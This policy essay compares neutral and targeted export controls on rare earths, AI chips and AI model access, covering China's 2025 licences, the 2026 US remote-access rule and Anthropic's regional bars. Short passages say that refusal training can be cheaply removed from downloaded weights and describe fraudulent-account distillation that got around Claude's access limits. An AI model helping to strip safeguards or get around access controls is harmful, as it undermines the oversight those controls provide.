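The example treats all delays as equally costly, but a late part can stop a factory. On 4 April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and for many of the alloys, compounds and magnets that contain them. The commerce ministry's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (MOFCOM, 2025) names no country, sets no minimum quantity and took effect on the day of issue. China called the controls "non-discriminatory", according to the news site StratNews Global. But the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) describes them as one of China's responses to President Trump's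 new tariffs.

The European Union buys 98 percent of its rare-earth magnets from China, and its carmakers need them for petrol and electric cars alike. The car-parts makers' association CLEPA reported in *Urgent action needed* that companies had submitted hundreds of export licence applications since early April, and that Chinese officials appeared to have approved about a quarter. Officials had rejected some applications on procedural grounds and asked other companies for commercially sensitive information. Several plants and production lines in Europe had shut down.

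In June the ministry seems to have handled the most urgent cases first, on European industry's advice, according to the *Statement on China's Export Controls on Rare Earth Elements* (2025) by the European Chamber, a lobby for European companies in China. A later update, CLEPA's *Progress in export license processing*, put approvals at 50 to 60 percent. It also reported that customs officers were investigating products the rule did not cover, and that extra checks could add a week or two. The controls were therefore too broad in practice as well as in wording.

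In September the Chamber reported that only 19 of 141 applications had succeeded, according to Table.Media's *Survey* (2025). That doesn't show that approvals fell, because the Chamber and CLEPA counted different groups of companies, and companies in trouble are more likely to ask a lobby for help. Smaller firms were among the worst affected, according to Fortune's *European firms still can’t easily get Chinese rare earths, says business lobby* (2025).

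By the end of the year, companies could estimate the effects of China's export controls. In a Chamber survey reported in Porylo's *China Export Controls Concerning*, 40 percent of firms said that approvals took longer than the official 45 days, and the same share said that the controls had added more than two months to deliveries. One firm expected that its extra costs could exceed €250 million, and another expected costs of about a fifth of its global revenue for 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Europeans Tally Huge Costs of China’s Controls on Critical Goods* (2025).

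A Chinese ministry spokesman gave a different account, saying the ministry had been approving all compliant applications for civilian use (Zhong 2025, *rare earth export licenses granted to 3 Chinese companies*). Both accounts can be true if "compliant" applications are hard to write. Neither side has published how many shipments to weapons makers the licensing rules stopped, so nobody outside the ministry can compare the benefit with the delays.

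The harm to Europe may also have been useful to China. The Financial Express' *China issues first batch of streamlined rare earth export licences* (2025) reported that the shortages gave Beijing enormous leverage in trade talks with Washington. Governments that only wanted to keep chips from dangerous users would have no such reason to hold up harmless orders, but they could still cause similar delays if they introduced a universal licence requirement overnight with too few officials to process applications.

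An overly broad rule can also weaken the government that imposes it. About a third of the European firms in the December survey planned to move some of their sourcing out of China. In April 2026 the Chamber was still warning that the restrictions could damage China's standing as a reliable supplier, according to Caixin's *Beijing's Rare Earth Controls Risk Undermining China as a Reliable Supplier* (2026). A chip licence that drove harmless buyers to other suppliers would likewise leave the licensing government with fewer shipments to check.

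### Wider rules, then a pause

In October 2025 China added five more rare earths to the list and began controlling certain industrial diamonds and battery technology. For the first time it also claimed control over foreign companies' goods made with Chinese rare earths, as the United States has long done with chips (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026). A German company would have needed a Chinese licence to sell certain magnets to an Indian customer if listed Chinese materials made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. It would also have had to give the customer a declaration of compliance, according to a translation by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University.

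These rules on foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December 2025. In November, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China paused the October measures for a year. On 9 November 2026 it extended the pause to 10 January 2027 as part of its negotiations with Washington, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

The truce did not cover the licensing requirements that China introduced in April 2025. The law firm Pillsbury's table of suspended measures lists no suspension for them, and Global Rift reported on 1 December 2026 that they remained in force. European carmakers still need Chinese approval for magnets containing dysprosium or terbium, although the tariff dispute that prompted the rule was between China and the United States.

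### How targeted rules leak

A buyer can get around a targeted rule by routing the same goods through a country the rule does not name, or by renting chips abroad instead of importing them. It can also buy similar goods from a supplier the rule does not bind. Neutral wording helps only against rerouting. If State E requires a licence for every destination, a trader can't avoid review by sending State E's chips to State A through a neighbour, but State F can still sell its own chips to State A.

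American buyers of antimony seem to have got around China's ban of December 2024 by rerouting, since imports from Thailand and Mexico jumped afterwards. The best evidence on other suppliers comes from *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre of American controls that applied to all buyers in China. It uses monthly exports of 32 kinds of chips, wafers and chip-making equipment from the United States and six other economies between January 2017 and August 2024.

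The researchers compared sales of restricted products to China with sales of the same products to other countries and sales of unrestricted products to China. This separates the effect of the controls from worldwide changes in demand and from overall changes in trade with China. They found that American chip exports to China fell by about 21 percent. American equipment exports did not change significantly, while equipment exports to China from the other economies rose by 66 percent, or about $11.5 billion a year.

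| Exporter | Estimated change in equipment exports to China |
|---|---|
| European Union | +139% |
| Singapore | +94% |
| Japan | +65% |
| Taiwan | −38% |

Bonnet and colleagues attribute Taiwan's fall to its close ties with the American chip industry. The average increase became pronounced only after about eight months, so an evaluation six months after the controls began would have missed most of it.

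The 66 percent figure may overstate the effect of the controls. China was subsidising new chip factories, and the study cannot fully separate that demand from the effect of the American rules. Allowing for changes in China's demand for broader groups of products lowered the estimate to about 37 percent. Chinese companies were also buying early because they expected Dutch and Japanese restrictions. The study shows that a large amount of trade moved to other suppliers, but it cannot show how much of that trade was dangerous, because trade records do not identify the machines and many may have been older models that no government wanted to stop.

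Its evidence on rerouting is weaker. American exports of the restricted products to Southeast Asia did not change significantly, but the other economies' equipment exports to the region rose by roughly half as much as their exports to China did. Some of those machines may have gone on to China, but the researchers did not track them, and Southeast Asia was building its own chip plants.

Direct sales to Russia nearly ended after most suppliers restricted them. In the same data, the six other economies' exports of restricted chips to Russia fell by 93 percent, and their exports of equipment fell by more than 99 percent. The researchers warn that the fall may reflect the sanctions that Western countries imposed after Russia invaded Ukraine. Their data also leave out exports from China and Hong Kong, which had not agreed to the restrictions and became Russia's main sources of chips.

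Sanctioned countries have also found new customers. Jamal Haidar's *Sanctions and export deflection* (2017) estimated that about two-thirds of the non-oil exports Iran seemed to have lost to sanctions had gone to countries that did not impose them. This is weak evidence about chip controls, which restrict what a country buys, because finding a new supplier of advanced chips is harder than finding a new buyer for carpets.

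Targeted rules can also affect harmless buyers they don't name. Matteo Crosignani and colleagues found that when the United States put export controls on a Chinese company, its American suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including some not under controls. Suppliers may have expected the controls to spread to more companies or decided that checking each customer was not worth the cost. If suppliers did the same in the invented example, the targeted licence would affect more than 48 harmless shipments, narrowing its advantage over the neutral licence.

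### Remedies that bring names back

Governments can reduce the number of harmless orders that a neutral licence delays by exempting orders that are very unlikely to be dangerous. Suppose the country in the example exempts 800 shipments to buyers it trusts, and one of those shipments is dangerous. Officials review the other 200, stop 19 dangerous shipments and delay 181 harmless ones. The neutral licence now stops 7 more dangerous shipments than the targeted one and causes 133 more delays. If reviews catch every dangerous shipment, the neutral licence is better whenever missing one does more harm than 19 delays. Without the exemption, the threshold was about 117 delays. The exemption works only if officials know which buyers to trust, so the government needs a list that names them.

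The rare earth licensing rules that China announced in April 2025 still have the same wording for every destination, but China has given the European Union a faster route to a licence. At a summit in July 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen acknowledged China's efforts to fast-track licences, and the two sides agreed to improve the arrangement. In October 2026 China said it was willing to keep the fast track for rare earths and magnets, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-China trade talks grapple with tariffs, rare earths, and export controls* (2026). The European Commission also runs an online tool where companies record their applications and can see how often the Commission has passed them to the Chinese authorities. Buyers whose governments have no such arrangement wait in the ordinary queue.

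Under the GATT, a fast track for one group of countries would raise the same Article I objection as a licence for State A only. A conduct test would be easier to defend on policy grounds. The exporting country could offer the fast track to any company that kept records of where each magnet went and let inspectors check them. Officials would still have to publish, or at least keep, a list of the companies that passed.

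A general licence lets an exporter make many shipments without applying each time. China issued its first batch for rare earths in December 2025. The Financial Express reported that they last a year and are issued for individual customers, and that the magnet maker JL Mag had received them for nearly all its clients and two rivals for some of theirs. The rule that requires licences names nobody, but these licences are tied to particular customers. They also suit large companies with regular orders better than small ones that buy a few magnets at a time.

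**Minimum quantities.** Exempting small orders could help those smaller buyers and give officials more time to review larger orders. But a smuggler could split a large order into many small ones, so officials would have to add up the orders of each buyer and its affiliates, which requires a register of names and owners. The minimum can also differ by destination. American rules generally cover foreign-made goods when controlled American content exceeds 25 percent of their value, but the limit is 10 percent for goods going to Iran, North Korea and a few other countries. The United States combined versions of all three remedies in the AI Diffusion Rule, which it issued for chips in January 2025.

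China has also added a blacklist to its neutral licence. On 24 July 2026 it banned exports of dual-use goods to 14 named organisations in the EU, including the German arms maker Rheinmetall, and barred foreign companies from passing Chinese-made items to them. Many observers saw this as a response to the EU's decision a day earlier to sanction 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong, according to SMM's *China Puts EU Entities in Export Control Watchlist, Targeting Rare-Earth Supply Chains* (2026). In October the two sides agreed to give advance warning of such listings and to be more open about how companies join and leave the lists. Like TikTok, a company on a blacklist at least knows it has a decision to contest, whereas a company left off the trusted list may receive no decision and may not know why its competitors get their magnets sooner.

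## How do neutral and targeted rules on AI chips and computing power compare?

American rules on AI chips have used nearly every kind of wording. They began in October 2022 with one named country, grew in January 2025 into a licence requirement for the whole world, and narrowed in November 2026 to a headquarters test and five more named countries. Because the exporting government and its main worry stayed the same, these rules offer about the best comparison of wordings available in export policy.

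### Closing one gap at a time

BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) recounts that the first rule covered advanced chips and the computers that contain them. It applied to chips above a threshold that combined computing power with the speed of links to other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which kept most of the computing power but had slower links.

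In October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* closed a gap by dropping the test based on the speed of links between chips. It closed two others by requiring a licence for sales to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, wherever the buyer was, and for sales to more than 40 other countries from which chips might travel on to China. Within a year, a rule about one country had come to depend on a performance test, a test of where the buyer's company was based, and a list of places.

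These controls did not cover rented chips. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the Washington law firm Wiley. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not import.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. On its face the rule was close to universal, because exporting advanced chips to any country would need a licence. Its exceptions and quotas then sorted the world into three groups:

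| Group | Members | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Closest partners | 18 named allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Local companies could mostly buy without a licence |
| Middle group | About 120 other countries | A cap of 790 million TPP per country through 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies |
| Embargoed | Macau and countries under a US arms embargo | Refusal in nearly all cases |

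Every country in the middle group had the same cap, equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That allowed one chip for roughly every 29,000 people in India and one for every 13 in Luxembourg.

The rule caused trouble by naming the countries it favoured. Ten members of the European Union were among the 18 partners and the other 17 were not, although goods move freely within the EU. Poland and Portugal, which were left out, had done nothing to earn a restriction and were not accused of anything, but they could see which countries ranked above them. The European Commission objected to the split. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which lobbies for American chip makers, criticised the rule's breadth, complaining of worldwide licensing and country quotas on mainstream products "regardless of use case or cluster size" (SIA 2025).

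In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It complained that the rule had demoted dozens of countries to second-tier status. The episode shows that a universal licence can provoke as much resentment as a blacklist if it publicly ranks countries. Because nobody enforced the rule, it provides no evidence on whether worldwide licensing would have kept more chips out of China.

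### Easier in Shanghai than in Singapore

The United States then loosened its policy towards China, the country it had first named. In January 2026 BIS began to consider applications to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming refusal. The new policy applied to chips below 21,000 TPP and a set memory speed. It required that a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States, and that the buyer screen for unauthorised remote users, according to the Federal Register (2026).

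BIS explained that the presumption of refusal still applied to Chinese companies' data centres outside China. A company based in Shanghai therefore had a better chance of getting H200s delivered to Shanghai than to its own subsidiary in Singapore. The control on data centres abroad, which was meant to stop companies from escaping the rule on China, had become stricter than that rule.

### What the November 2026 rule does

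The next change followed a scandal in Singapore. Megaspeed, a cloud company based there, allegedly funnelled more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chip shipments to Chinese firms through its subsidiaries in the region, according to Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. On 16 November the Commerce Department released the interim final rule, which took effect three days later. The department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

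The rule leaves BIS's old opinions on cloud computing partly in place and reaches the renting of chips through the chips themselves. An exporter has to work through these questions:

1. Will the chips go into a data centre outside the United States? The country does not matter.
2. Will the data centre provide computing power to a company with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country in group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo?
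3. Will that computing power exceed 12,000,000 TPP, counting all sites that work together as one?
4. Is the work anything other than a commercial recommender system, the software that suggests products or posts?

If the exporter knows that all four answers are yes, it needs a licence, and officials judge each application case by case. American export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so an exporter can't protect itself by not asking. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that a data centre's operator also needs a licence if it takes on such a customer after buying the chips. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence by mid-February 2027 to keep serving them. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements about the legality of those earlier arrangements contestable.

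Another part of the rule requires a licence for any advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of the customer or the size of the order. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments monthly, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The rule also formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

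### How many chips is 12,000,000 TPP?

TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 can do about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Nvidia's and AMD's published speeds give these figures:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
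| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | about 575 |
| Nvidia GB300 | about 60,000 | about 200 |
| Nvidia Rubin | about 140,000 | about 86 |

Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72, so three racks exceed the threshold. That is small compared with the data centres where leading companies train their models, which hold tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Because the threshold is fixed while chips improve, it covers smaller installations with each generation of chips. A company could still stay under the threshold by renting 700 H200s from each of several unconnected data centres. It would struggle to train one large model that way, but it could run a finished model for many users.

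### Names, tests and an exemption

The November rule mixes several of the forms that a chip clause can take:

| Provision | What triggers it | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000,000 TPP in a data centre | The amount of computing power | Neutral |
| Recommender exemption | The use of the chips | Neutral |
| Headquarters in a D:5 country | Where a company or its parent is based | Status test, with the targets in a separate list |
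| Macau | Its name | Explicitly targeted |
| Five countries at risk of diversion | Their names | Explicitly targeted, and open to additions |
| Exemption for American companies | Headquarters in the United States | Status test that favours one named state |

Neither BIS's announcement nor the rule's summary mentions China, but American politicians were more direct. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs that House committee, welcomed the rule because the best chips were not for sale to "our foremost enemy". His statement made it unlikely that the rule's indirect wording would conceal its target.

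The headquarters test is easy to apply, since a supplier can usually find out where a customer's parent company is registered or run. Companies can also escape it by moving. The makers of Manus, an AI agent, moved their headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, and other founders could do the same. BIS expects suppliers to check for direct and indirect Chinese ownership or control, which makes a nominal move less useful. But a company that really changes both its owners and its country falls outside the test, even if its staff and customers stay the same.

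The five countries are on the list because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". This is in effect a test of conduct, but it has no fixed standard for how far the risk must fall before Malaysia, for example, can be removed. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS will also consider penalties for countries that "tolerate evasion", including import restrictions and a lower status under American export controls.

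Being on the list also affects a country's chip designers. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued in January, requires chip factories to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips until somebody shows otherwise. For designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips, the November rule removes some of the ways to rebut that presumption. A Singaporean company that designs chips for another purpose may therefore face more checks because smugglers have used Singapore. Meanwhile, the United Arab Emirates is not subject to the licence requirement that the November rule restored for group D:4, because BIS moved it out of that group in July.

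### How the named countries responded

China objected the next day. A foreign ministry spokesperson called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" and long-arm jurisdiction, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and said China would take countermeasures if Washington insisted on "going its own way" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The ministry had made the same accusation about the Dutch and Japanese controls, which did not name a target.

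China's threat was conditional, and China did not carry it out in the first days. The rule came out while President Trump was on his way to meet President Xi (Reuters, *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia*, 2026). The two leaders were friendly in Shenzhen on 19 November but left the chip dispute unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). China then extended its pause on mineral export curbs. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) attributes the restraint to Xi's wish for stable relations before a party leadership congress in 2027, and says Beijing is waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule.

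China answered the American package of December 2024 with a mineral ban within a day. Its response to the rule of November 2026 was milder. That rule avoids naming China in places, but the trade truce and the summit explain the milder response better than the wording does, because Chinese officials treated it as aimed at China from the start.

The Southeast Asian governments were conciliatory. Ang reports that Singapore defended its reputation, said it did not condone companies using their association with the country to evade other countries' laws, and began talks with American officials. A Thai vice minister said Thailand did not want to be a transshipment hub and would examine data centres more closely. Indonesia was reviewing the effect on investment. These countries had more to lose from a quarrel than China did, and the rule raised a problem they could work on. But some of them were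 cooperating before the rule appeared. Indonesian officials had already raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary at the FBI's request and found server racks with the chips missing, and Malaysia was checking on re-exports three days before the rule.

Malaysia has since tried to limit its concessions. On 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that his government would accept an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States. It would not accept similar limits on Chinese or other investors, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). This condition covers chips leaving Malaysia, whereas the November rule covers chips entering it, so the talks already extend beyond that rule. Anwar's position would also give each investor's home government control over that investor's output,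 a test based on nationality that he was willing to apply to everyone.

### Sellers who refuse more than the law requires

The rule lets a data centre rent up to 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies without a licence. Sellers have reportedly gone further, telling "neoclouds", smaller companies that rent out AI chips, that they will not supply chips to any that rent capacity to Chinese firms (Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). A Chinese game studio that rents ten chips would lose access to them, although the rule does not cover it.

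Nvidia has also reportedly told the firms that build its AI servers to stop sending them to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, although the rule requires only a licence there. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, adds that banks have put loans for related projects on hold. Sellers have reason to be this cautious, because checking whether a customer is Chinese takes minutes, while measuring how much computing power it uses across linked sites takes continuous monitoring, and a mistake could lead to prosecution. A status test therefore tends to be broader in practice than as written, even with a generous threshold.

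Sellers' caution may be justified, because many chips seem to have leaked. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. Part of their evidence is that China's recorded server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's recorded server exports to China. Taiwan lists the first country a server goes to and China lists the country that made it, so a server shipped through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures. The gap also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. But servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests they are AI machines. The analysts sell data on this market, and trade figures cannot identify individual chips, so the estimate is better treated as a sign of large leakage than as a measurement.

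### The same rule without names

Suppose BIS rewrote the rule as a destination-neutral one: nobody may export or transfer advanced chips to any data centre abroad that will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to any one user, unless they have a licence. The headquarters test, the five countries and the American exemption would all go. A stricter version could apply the same limit to data centres inside the United States, which would need a different law, since export controls generally apply to goods that leave the country. The three versions would require a licence in different cases:

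| Who wants the chips | November 2026 rule | Neutral rule for exports | Neutral rule including the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese company renting 2,000 H200s in Malaysia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| French company renting 2,000 H200s in Sweden | No | Yes | Yes |
| American company installing 2,000 H200s in Malaysia | No | Yes | Yes |
| Malaysian hospital group buying 50 H200s | Yes | No | No |
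| Chinese company renting 2,000 H200s in Texas | No | No | Yes |
| American company using 2,000 H200s in Texas | No | No | Yes |

The redraft would free the Malaysian hospitals, whose 50 chips are far below the threshold, and would remove Malaysia's and Singapore's grievance. It would also answer SIA's complaint that the Diffusion Rule ignored cluster size. Its burden would fall on the friendly companies and laboratories that now rent large numbers of chips without needing permission. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, for instance, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, about seven times the threshold, so giving one research group a seventh of the machine would require a licence.

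Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. Only the strictest version of the rule, which covers the United States too, would close that gap or bind OpenAI, Google and the other American developers whose training runs are among the largest in the world. A government that worries about China's army has little reason to accept this burden, but one that worries about what any very powerful AI system might do has a strong reason, since the danger does not depend on where the developer is registered. BIS cites military and intelligence uses, including weapons of mass destruction and cyber-espionage, as its reason, which fits the narrower rule.

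Neutral wording would also push the threshold up. A limit of three racks of chips is tolerable when it affects only companies from a short list of countries, but applied to everyone it would flood officials with harmless applications. A limit a hundred times higher, about 20,000 GB300s, would leave perhaps a few dozen users worldwide to review, but it would also let a Chinese military contractor rent 19,000 without review. Watching everyone as closely as a government could watch a small targeted group would require many more officials.

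Reporting is a less burdensome alternative to licensing. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of all their foreign customers and report any that trained large models that could be used for cyberattacks. The proposal treated all foreign customers alike and blocked no transactions. It would have shown officials which customers to examine, but it would also have exposed the business of customers from friendly countries. Americans would again have been exempt.

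### Europe's count of operations

The European Union's AI Act has a neutral compute threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. It must test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold because of, for example, its abilities or number of users. The Commission must publish a list of the models covered, so the Act leads to a list of specific models chosen by general criteria.

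The American threshold measures how fast a cluster can compute, while the European one measures how much computation has gone into a model. At 16 bits per operation, a cluster at the American limit of 12,000,000 TPP can perform 750,000 trillion operations per second. Training rarely achieves more than about 40 percent of that peak, or 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. At that rate, the cluster would take about 33 million seconds, or nearly 13 months, to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A company that stayed just under the American threshold could still train a model that European law treats as a systemic risk.

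Unlike the American rule, the AI Act applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, so France's Mistral has the same duties as OpenAI or a Chinese company. As with Europe's gatekeeper law for platforms, most of the developers above the threshold are American or Chinese, so the act could still face a complaint of de facto discrimination. Less is at stake, though, because the act requires developers to test and report and does not normally deny them anything.

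The EU AI Act's neutrality also limits its reach. The act does not cover models that their developers never offer in Europe, or systems used exclusively for military purposes. The count of training operations depends on the developer's own records. Developers also keep finding ways to get more ability from the same number of operations, so a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ may come to match one that used more. The Commission can change this threshold without passing a new law.

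### Asking the chip where it is

The headquarters test and the list of diversion countries are substitutes for knowing where a chip is and what it is doing. Several proposals call for checking the chip directly, which would let a rule treat every owner alike. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require a location check on exported advanced chips, and Nvidia later developed location-checking software that customers can choose to install.

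The usual method of checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. The chip holds a secret key that nobody can read out. A trusted server nearby sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 5 milliseconds means the signal travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, and the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server. If the server were in Singapore, a reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so a chip can appear farther away than it is but never nearer.

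A thief who extracted the key could put it in another device near the server. Chips that stay offline would never respond, so a rule would need a penalty for failing to respond, such as an inspection or a refusal to sell the owner more chips. That penalty would rest on a conduct test, which officials could apply to a data centre in Ohio as easily as to one in Johor.

Location checks would help against smuggling but not remote access, because a company in Beijing can use a chip in Malaysia without moving it. Checking what a chip is used for is harder. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed in 2023 that chips store occasional fingerprints of the model they are training. Developers would declare their large training runs, and inspectors would compare the fingerprints on a sample of chips with the declarations. The fingerprints would reveal little about the model. Researchers at the RAND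 Corporation, an American think tank, have studied chips that connect at full speed only to a small fixed group of others, which would let a buyer run models but make training a large one slow. Neither idea has had a large-scale trial, and chips already sold would lack the features.

States that buy the chips may not see uniform checks as neutral. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a "back door", citing American lawmakers' calls for location tracking. Nvidia denied that it did. The bill's location requirement would have applied to chips in other countries as well as China, but an American law would have required an American company to build the checks. A buyer in Beijing could reasonably wonder who else would have the results. Chinese regulators would have more reason to trust checks that they had helped design and that also ran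 on chips in American data centres.

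## How do neutral and targeted rules on access to AI models compare?

A company that can't buy AI chips can still use a model that somebody else trained. It can query the model over the internet, get the developer's approval to use a restricted release, or download the model's weights and run them itself. Governments and AI companies have restricted each of these routes based on users' nationality, ownership, location, identity and behaviour.

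### Three ways in

| Route | What the user gets | What the provider can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Public service, such as ChatGPT | Answers from a model on the provider's computers | Read queries, refuse requests, close the account |
| Selected access | The same, for approved users only | The same, with fewer users to watch |
| Downloadable ("open") weights | A copy of the model | Nothing |

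A rule that covers one route of access to a model often fails on another. Requiring an export licence for model weights doesn't stop someone in Beijing from querying a model on a server in Virginia, because the weights never leave Virginia. Closing accounts has no effect on copies that people have already downloaded.

Weights are also much easier to smuggle than chips. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at eight bits each, takes up one terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can send in a little over two hours. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues did this to the largest of Meta's Llama 2 chat models for less than $200.

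### A licence for weights

In January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS created export classification 4E091 for model weights. It covered closed-weight models (those with unpublished weights) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Faegre Drinker (2025)), ten times the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. As with chips, the licence requirement applied worldwide but mostly exempted companies based in the United States or its 18 favoured allies. The control therefore used a neutral technical test for models, but its exceptions depended on where a company was based.

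The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) left open weights out of the controls in its *AI Diffusion Rule*, since American export law generally does not cover published information. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, so the controls would have covered fewer closed models as open models improved. In the rule, BIS warned cloud companies about customers with foreign parent companies, because an American subsidiary could have a model trained on rented chips and receive the weights without anything crossing a border.

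BIS never enforced 4E091 and, as Morrison Foerster notes, removed it in November 2026. The control would probably have delayed few harmless users, because the leading American developers sold access to their best models without releasing the weights. It would mainly have limited where those developers could store copies of the weights abroad.

### A Swedish carmaker with a Chinese owner

Companies also set their own access rules. OpenAI's published list of countries and territories where people may use its services leaves out China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In July 2024 the company began blocking developers' traffic from places not on the list. Microsoft, which also sells OpenAI's models, continued to let eligible Chinese customers use them through its cloud service.

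Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, had a similar list. According to its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), companies from excluded countries kept gaining access, for instance through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. In September 2025 Anthropic barred any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region. It reasoned that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or help intelligence services wherever they operate. An executive put the lost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

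An ownership test covers many firms that pose no obvious danger. As worded, Anthropic's ownership rule applies to Volvo Cars, because the Chinese group Geely owns most of the Swedish company. The cutoff is also arbitrary, since a venture split equally between a Chinese firm and a French one is not "more than" half Chinese-owned, though Anthropic could still exclude it for being under Chinese control.

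BIS set a slightly different threshold when it extended the Entity List to subsidiaries that same month. Its Affiliates Rule applied to companies at least 50 percent owned by listed firms, so it would cover an evenly split venture if the Chinese half belonged to a listed firm. International Trade Insights (2025) reports that BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025, as part of a trade deal with China. Anthropic's restriction could not be part of that deal, because it is in a private company's terms of service.

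The bar worked better on companies that operate openly than on those willing to hide. ByteDance's coding tool Trae, which had offered Claude outside China, dropped it in November 2025. But in February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They used Claude's answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. Intermediaries resold them access, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

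In September 2026, American security agencies described the same practice on a larger scale, saying that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from American models since at least late 2024, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Some of this happened before Anthropic tightened its rule, but Anthropic's regional restrictions already excluded companies based in China. So the status test excluded Volvo, which had no reason to lie, but failed to keep out some of the developers that Anthropic worried about most.

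Exclusion can also strengthen rivals. *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025), an AFP report in Dawn, says that the absence of OpenAI's products from China spurred the growth of Chinese models.

### Eleven American partners

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public, because the model was much better than its predecessors at hacking. A programme called Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

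The decision to restrict Mythos Preview was based on a test of what the model can do. Such a test is neutral between users, but its results can be disputed. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

Anthropic then chose the users by name. The eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, were all American, and more than 40 other organisations received access. American companies make much of the software the world depends on, so a neutral criterion such as "maintains widely used software" might have produced a similar list. But a published criterion would have let a German software maker or an Indian payments network argue that it qualified.

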